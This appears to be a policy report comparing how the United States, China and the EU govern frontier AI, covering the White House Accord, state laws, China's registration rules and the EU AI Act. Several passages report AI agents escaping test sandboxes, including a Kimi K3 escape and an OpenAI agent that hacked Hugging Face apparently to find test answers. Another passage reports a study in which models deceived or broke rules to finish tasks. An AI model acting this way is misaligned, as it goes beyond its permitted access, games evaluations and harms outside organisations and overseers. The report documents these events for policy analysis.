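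On 30 September Reuters reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and can act against deceptive claims, but it has no general power to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

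In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). The Force may give foreign governments a single office to contact, but coordinating agencies doesn't give it authority over developers.

### Calls to slow down, and the White House Accord

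Some of the pressure for restraint comes from the developers. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. The Indian news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, endorsed Amodei's view.

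Trump refused, and on 24 September, the day he received President Xi Jinping in Washington, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). iDNES.cz reports that he doesn't share the fear that people could lose control of AI and maintains that nobody can slow its development.

His worry about China has some basis. If the Institute for Progress is right about the American lead, a unilateral American pause of about half a year could erase it. But part of China's progress seems to come from distilling American models, so if American companies stopped releasing better ones, Chinese progress would probably slow too, and the pause would take longer to erase the lead.

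Competing companies may break antitrust law if they agree among themselves on a pause that delays their products. They would probably want the government's protection first, but the administration opposes slowing down.

The administration offered self-regulation instead. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

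The Accord is one page long and describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and in use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an independent auditor or evaluator. A board committee receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also sets no technical standards for the auditors' work. Although Trump signed it, the promises are the companies' own, so a foreign government couldn't treat them as commitments by the United States.

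On 3 December administration officials met the signatories to set dates. The White House statement, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes, gives these:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
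| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The Accord's deadlines make it easier to judge, although the one for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for the standards. According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They will therefore have a large say in what their auditors look for. The first useful evidence will be whom they hire and whether those auditors can publish their findings.

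### State laws and federal pre-emption

Developers' firmest legal duties come from state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same compute threshold and have similar aims.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue |
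| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

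California also requires a report within 24 hours when an incident puts lives in imminent danger. Neither law lets officials block a release because they think a model is unsafe. The fines are small for companies this large, so the laws probably work mainly by exposing developers to public criticism and lawsuits.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify models, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Such an approval process would address a weakness of the Accord, under which companies choose their own auditors. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up frontier AI, in SB 315.

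The administration wants federal law to override, or pre-empt, most state AI rules, but it has so far failed to get a statute. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and made some federal broadband money unavailable to states with "onerous" AI laws. The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and in July the FTC proposed a policy statement on when federal rules override state ones.

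None of these steps repealed a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to repeal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But federal pressure can influence state legislation without pre-empting it. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier developers passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

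A narrower proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would cover developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. After the November elections, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Technology companies want a single standard because they would otherwise have to follow conflicting definitions and duties. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objects to even a three-year freeze on state laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI". As of early December, no federal statute overrode SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

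State laws help other countries by making American developers publish information. But the president can't easily offer these laws in a negotiation, because the Constitution bars states from making treaties and the federal government can't order state officials to carry out a federal programme. Californian incident reports, for example, go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the federal government but doesn't have to. To keep a promise to warn partners about incidents, the federal government would need its own way of getting information from companies.

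### How the United States can bind itself

A president can make a political statement and conclude some executive agreements alone, while a treaty needs 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators attend. Both houses of Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as they often do for trade deals. This is easier than approving a treaty because legislation usually needs only 60 Senate votes to end debate. The legislation can also include the domestic rules that companies must follow.

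Secrecy is less of a problem than it once was, because since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress the texts of significant non-binding arrangements as well as binding agreements. Members can object early, but they usually can't stop a president from making a political promise.

The United States can leave an international agreement much more easily than it can join one. Barack Obama accepted the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined it, and Trump left again. Trump also abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was a political commitment. A treaty doesn't remove the risk of withdrawal. The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988, and Trump took the country out of it in 2019 without another Senate vote.

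A domestic statute is harder to undo. If Congress required testing before release, a later president could enforce the law weakly but couldn't repeal it alone. Partners should therefore care at least as much about American legislation as about what the agreement is called.

### What the new Congress could change

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will then be able to summon witnesses and demand documents without Republican support. Their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and the administration's decisions on chip exports.

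Passing laws will be harder. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to end debate. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. A treaty would need the same 11 senators, and only the president could submit one.

Both parties show some signs of support. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has Republican and Democratic co-chairs. But Trahan may advance a reworked FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. That would give federal officials some of the information they now lack.

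Congress could also limit what the president can offer in negotiations. Members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If that ban passed, any president would need Congress's approval to offer those chips in exchange for Chinese safety commitments.

### The five tests

The United States passes the capability test more clearly than any other government. It has jurisdiction over the leading developers and most of the world's AI compute, so few commitments on closed frontier models would have much effect without it.

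The United States' willingness to join a commitment depends on what it requires. The administration would probably agree to exchange warnings about cyberattacks, protect model weights from theft or compare testing methods. But Trump has ruled out international controls on development, and a limit on training would conflict directly with his aim of dominance. The developers' calls for restraint show some domestic support for a slower pace, but they don't change what he is willing to sign.

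For any promise about companies, the United States is weakest on legal power. Suppose Washington promised its partners that every frontier model would undergo a month of government testing before release, and one developer refused. The government could not compel it under either the June order or the Accord. The Commerce Department might block foreign users, but the company could still release the model at home. California could fine the company for failing to publish its safety framework, but not for refusing a federal test. The president has much more power over his own agencies and armed forces, so Washington would have the legal power to keep a promise to maintain an incident channel or limit a military use.

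Foreign governments can check US compliance only in part. They can read the developers' published frameworks, and American journalists, courts and congressional committees often expose failures. Anthropic announced the June export order on the day it arrived. But the NSA's tests are classified, the Accord doesn't guarantee outsiders access to audit reports, and military systems are mostly closed to inspection.

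US commitments on AI are not durable. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and his administration has repeatedly changed its policy on chip exports. His term ends in January 2029, and a successor could discard executive orders and political statements just as quickly. A bipartisan statute would be more likely to last, but Congress would have to pass one.

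## China: strong control over companies, and little that outsiders can check

The Chinese government can keep a chatbot off the domestic market until its developer passes a security assessment. No American agency has that power. So far Chinese officials have used it mainly to control political and other content, and most of their guidance on catastrophic risk is voluntary. Foreign governments can see little of how officials apply the assessments or the guidance.

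### What China's leaders want

China's leaders want companies and public services to use AI throughout the economy. In the AI Plus plan of August 2025, the State Council (China's cabinet) set targets for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the core "smart economy" industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

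The leadership also wants to stop depending on foreign chips. In its proposals for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits. US export controls make this more urgent. Contributors to the US security site Lawfare said almost every AI researcher they met in China complained about a shortage of computing power.

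Political control shapes how officials define risk. State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed six risks from AI in a September 2026 article, which HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」* summarises. He put political security first, saying hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours. Foreign restrictions on technology came fourth, and AI escaping human control was not on the list.

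China wants a larger say in international AI rules. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July 2025, describes AI as an "international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The plan supports a central role for the United Nations, common technical standards and help for developing countries. A year later in Shanghai, Xi repeated these aims and urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese officials often make about US chip controls.

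### What a company must do before and after a public release

Most of the duties apply only when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company that wants to launch a chatbot there goes through roughly these steps:

1. Before the project proceeds, an ethics committee reviews it. Ten government bodies made such committees compulsory for companies, universities and research institutes in April 2026, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).
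2. The company carries out a security assessment. It tests the training data and the model's answers against a standard from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.
3. The company registers the model and its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Provincial officials examine the application before national ones do. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model usually has a shorter local procedure.
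4. From the first day of service, the company labels what the model generates. Since September 2025 it has had to put a hidden label in each file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, a notice that users can see or hear.
5. After launch, the company must remove illegal content, correct the model and report the problem. Officials can inspect the service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms.

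The 2024 version of TC260's standard for the security assessment lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and theft of trade secrets. Testers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers they sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything that sounds political.

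Services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", such as AI companions, have had extra duties since 15 July 2026. Providers must intervene when a user is in serious danger, for example of suicide, and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Children under 14 need a parent's consent, and no provider may offer minors a virtual partner or relative. Concordia AI says officials dropped a draft requirement for a human to take over conversations with users in serious danger, and exempted tutoring bots and office assistants. Companies evidently have some influence over the rules, even though they can't refuse to comply.

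The system has large gaps in its coverage of frontier risk. The 2023 rules on generative AI, which are the basis for registration, exempt models that a company develops or uses only internally. A laboratory could therefore use a powerful unreleased model to write code or run experiments without registering it. The rules also work better for hosted services, which officials can shut down, than for open weights.

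### Content rules and catastrophic risk

A model could pass the security assessment and still be dangerous. The questions mainly test whether its answers are acceptable, so officials learn little about whether it could break into a network during a long task or evade its operators. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of China specialists from Stanford University's DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that China imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build applications on.

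The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translation can hide which one a speaker means. An official who promises better *anquan* may be thinking of weapons, data leaks or criticism of the Party. A foreign government seeking a commitment on catastrophic risk would have to name the risks.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is China's first national cybersecurity statute to address AI. Its AI clause supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. The clause is legally binding but doesn't set detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. It mainly gives regulators a statutory basis for more specific rules later.

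TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework deals with catastrophic risk much more directly. In the 2024 version, the committee wrote that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Framework 2.0, from September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. It also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is and where and how widely people use it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

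Framework 2.0 is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, suggests treating it as a preview of future standards and perhaps regulations, because the CAC guided the work. The regulator has been slow to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and it uses the yearly frameworks to keep its influence, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

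In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the successor to Framework 2.0, TC260 warns that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own improvement, and asks whether people will be able to predict and control where that leads. But it still calls innovation the "first priority". According to OhmyNews, it also recommends giving each AI agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, and requiring human approval for high-risk actions.

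Binding rules on agents may follow. In May 2026 three government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, believes it would be the first in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

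| Instrument | Date | Main subject | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force August 2023 | Content, training data and registration | Yes |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | Marking AI-generated content | Yes |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | General clause on AI | The clause sets no detailed duties |
| Ethics review measures | Issued April 2026 | Internal review of research and products | Yes |
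| Human-like interaction rules | In force July 2026 | Emotional companions | Yes |
| Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2025 and 2026 | Many risks, including loss of control | No |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting | Behaviour of AI agents | It would |

A comprehensive AI law is further off. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft. Three groups of legal scholars have written their own drafts, while articles in state media argued in April 2026 that it was too early for a single law. The government can already control individual services without one, but a general law could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before using a model internally, which current rules don't clearly do.

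### How seriously Chinese developers take frontier risk

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and test models before release, but did not say what test results would make them stop. Zhipu had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, under which companies agree to set such thresholds.

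Chinese developers have published relatively few evaluations of dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model included safety tests, but it appeared months after DeepSeek released the weights, too late for outsiders to use the results to object to the release. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains models, published a wider set of tests that year, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication.

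Some companies became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. ByteDance created a new safety department, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and Moonshot restricted its Kimi model's use for cyberattacks, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026). Moonshot had a reason to act, because in August Kimi K3 got around the isolated environment in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it.

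A large state-affiliated think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, also runs safety assessments. Companies register to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a developer that expected a poor result could stay away.

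The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to a separate Carnegie Endowment paper (2025). It is a network of existing universities and research bodies, without a large testing laboratory of its own. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that in July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the Shanghai conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The association gives foreign institutes someone to talk to, but it has no known power to make a company submit a model.

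Academic work on AI safety has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier safety per month over the preceding six months and identified 11 key research groups. Concordia AI's later database contains more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month. The two counts may use different criteria, and a rising number of papers doesn't show that developers use the findings.

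Chinese researchers can evidently publish alarming results about agents, including some unflattering to the industry, at least when the subject is technical. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten leading models in situations where an agent could complete its task only through harmful action. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Better reasoning didn't reduce the rate, but it shifted the misbehaviour from deception towards openly breaking rules and justifying it.

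Much of this evidence comes from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore that also advises on policy. It belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, which gives it good access but also a reason to stay on good terms with officials. It still reports some unfavorable findings. In May 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving in frontier models but safety against loss of control was stagnating.

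### Real concern, or a bid for influence and chips?

Analysts disagree about why Chinese leaders now talk so much about AI risk, though some see real concern. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says Xi's Shanghai speech was the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control specifically in AI. Lu adds that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, but that this changed as Chinese models approached the frontier.

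Other officials have described the danger in more detail. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for vigilance against models that escape sandboxes and attack outside systems. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects statements dating back to 2017 in which Chinese officials and public figures supported international cooperation. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to developing superintelligence, so it has a reason to emphasise signs that China would take part.

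The mandatory standard on agents is better evidence of concern than any of these statements, because Chinese companies would have to pay to comply with it and few foreigners would notice. The ethics committees are also better evidence for the same reasons, although companies may treat them as paperwork.

The sceptics also have good evidence. Xi called for human control and condemned the overuse of national security in the same short passage of his speech. TC260's Framework 3.0 lists supply cut-offs caused by foreign export controls among AI's "inherent" safety risks, according to OhmyNews. If an international agreement adopted that definition, China could argue that the United States had to relax its chip controls to make AI safer.

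When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supported a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A day later, a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports. China Daily's suspicion has some basis, since a pause that froze the current ranking would favour the leading companies. It also suggests that China will judge proposals partly by who would benefit.

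Open models spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries and help China's developers work around chip restrictions, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a rare opportunity for China to make other countries depend on its technology. She also expects more testing before release, and Jamestown says officials may regulate open models in tiers according to risk. China had adopted new export controls on AI by late October, but Concordia AI doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases.

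Another objection to relying on Chinese safety rules comes from China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which argues that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the official idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A joint standard for testing models could help Chinese officials enforce censorship if it let each government define "harmful content". A standard limited to cyberattacks or biological weapons would reduce that risk.

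A government can worry about agents escaping control and also use that worry to bargain for chips. Chinese leaders would give stronger evidence of concern if they accepted a restriction that put China at a disadvantage, such as delaying the release of a powerful open model, without getting chips in return. Z.ai's staged release is a small step in that direction, but it isn't clear whether officials asked for it.

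### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest institutional proposal is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair.

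WAICO's founders include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). Of the eight governments compared here, only China and Russia are listed as founders in the published accounts. A WAICO safety rule could therefore cover Chinese developers but not American ones.

For developing countries, the attraction is mostly practical. Xi offered 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional organisations and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects this diplomacy to the appeal of cheap, powerful models that governments can download and adapt. A country that runs its public services on Chinese models has a reason to want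 a say in the rules for those models.

Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies haven't done particularly well, and she wants to see a wider range of members before she believes this one is working. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences.

Xi said in July that WAICO had "come into being", but members normally still have to ratify an agreement of this kind. No ratifications had been widely reported by early December 2026. Public descriptions of the agreement include no duty to test models, report incidents or admit inspectors. For now, WAICO is a place to discuss standards and distribute technical help.

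### The five tests

China passes the capability test for most commitments on frontier AI. It has jurisdiction over the strongest developers outside the United States and over most of the computing power they use. The main limits on its control are the chips its companies rent abroad and the model weights they have already published.

China's willingness to join a safety commitment depends on the terms. It would probably agree to share warnings about dangerous agents, compare testing methods or work through the UN, since all three fit its stated policy. Unlike Anthropic, it hasn't proposed putting outside monitors inside AI companies, and it would probably resist foreign ones. A cap on training compute would be even harder for China to accept, because it could lock in the American lead while export controls stayed in place.

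Legal power is China's greatest strength. If China promised partners that every public model would undergo a month of testing for cyber capabilities, the CAC could make that a condition of registration. The CAC published draft rules on human-like interaction in December 2025 and had final ones in force seven months later. China would need new rules to cover models that companies use only internally, but it has no opposition parties or independent courts to block them. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, so he could order the armed forces to observe a limit on military AI.

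Checkability is the weakest of the five. Foreigners can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without permission, as British and American officials did with Kimi K3. This makes such models easier to check than closed American ones. But foreigners can't see the registration files, unreleased models or training runs, and China has no free press or independent legislature to expose a breach. Outsiders could check an agreement on published models fairly easily, but checking one on training would require access that China has never offered.

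A crisis is a greater threat to China's commitments than a change of leader. Xi faces no term limit, and Chinese AI policy has consistently emphasized human control. But in 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. US officials also accused China of breaking a 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets through hacking. Partners should assume that a dispute over Taiwan or chips could interrupt cooperation on AI, even if China still found it useful.

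## The European Union and the United Kingdom: binding rules in one, model testing in the other

The European Commission can order a frontier developer to hand over its safety documents and can fine it for giving false ones. The British government has no such power, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing models before release since 2023, longer than any other government body. Most of the models that matter to either come from American or Chinese companies.

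### One model's path through the AI Act

Suppose a Californian developer plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sell it in Europe. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI apply because the model can generate language and its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP, the threshold given in the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

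The compute used to train this model also exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law presumes that it has "high impact capabilities" and treats it as posing systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The Commission must update the threshold when technology requires it, but the text in force in late July 2026 still had the original figure.

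Article 52 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A model trained on 20,000 chips, each performing 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would cross the threshold about 19 days into a 96-day run. But the developer can calculate this from its plans, so the two weeks probably start before training does. The Commission should therefore hear about the model months before its release.

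A developer can contest the presumption. It has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Otherwise it has four further duties:

- **Evaluation.** The developer tests the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
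- **Risk reduction.** It assesses systemic risks that the model could cause in the EU and reduces them.
- **Incident reporting.** It tracks serious incidents and reports them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- **Security.** It protects the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack.

The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing the model, whereas in China a public chatbot can't launch until officials have registered it. The EU relies on the developer to do the work and on the threat of penalties if it does so badly.

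### The Code of Practice

The Act describes its duties in short, general terms, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories set risk levels in advance, decide how they will respond if a model reaches one, and send the AI Office a report on each model by its release. They must also use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. A first incident report is due within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15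 days for most other serious harm.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Meta has to show that it meets the same duties another way, and the Commission has said it may ask companies that haven't signed for more information. Signing therefore mostly makes compliance more predictable. For other governments, the safety chapter is probably the most useful part of the EU system, because American companies have already accepted it and a joint commitment could borrow its definitions and deadlines.

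### The Commission's powers and the first requests

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

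Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Recall works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights have been published.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received a request, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web.

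In the most serious cases, tests went wrong. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws when an agent used a previously unknown flaw to get from the test environment to the internet. The agent then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, through weak passwords or pages with no login.

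Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that companies had reported incidents to the AI Office but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the AI Office therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

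The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December, although several news outlets described its requests as an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not yet found a breach of these rules or issued a fine under them.

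### Does the Act cover a failed test?

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply to the summer's incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules apply only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

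The lawyers' reading would let a developer avoid responsibility for harm to outsiders because it had intended only a test, which seems an odd purpose for an exemption. The Commission's reading is hard to find in the text, since an agent that escapes hasn't been put on the market. If the models were already on sale in Europe, the Commission could more easily argue that their developers had assessed the risks badly. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

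The EU's courts may eventually have to decide. If they side with the lawyers, the EU will have much the same gap as China, whose registration rules exempt models that a company uses only internally. The EU could then promise its partners reports on released models, but not on accidents involving internal ones.

### What the Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change was to delay the rules for "high-risk" uses, which require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The rules for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

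The Omnibus left the 10²⁵ threshold, the duties for models with systemic risk and the August 2026 start of enforcement in place. A government that heard only that Europe had "delayed the AI Act" could wrongly conclude that these frontier rules were on hold. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

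### Where EU authority ends

The Act exempts military, defence and national-security uses based on a system's purpose, regardless of who made it. If Mistral sells a model to businesses and the French armed forces adapt a copy, the Commission can inspect the commercial model but not the military use.

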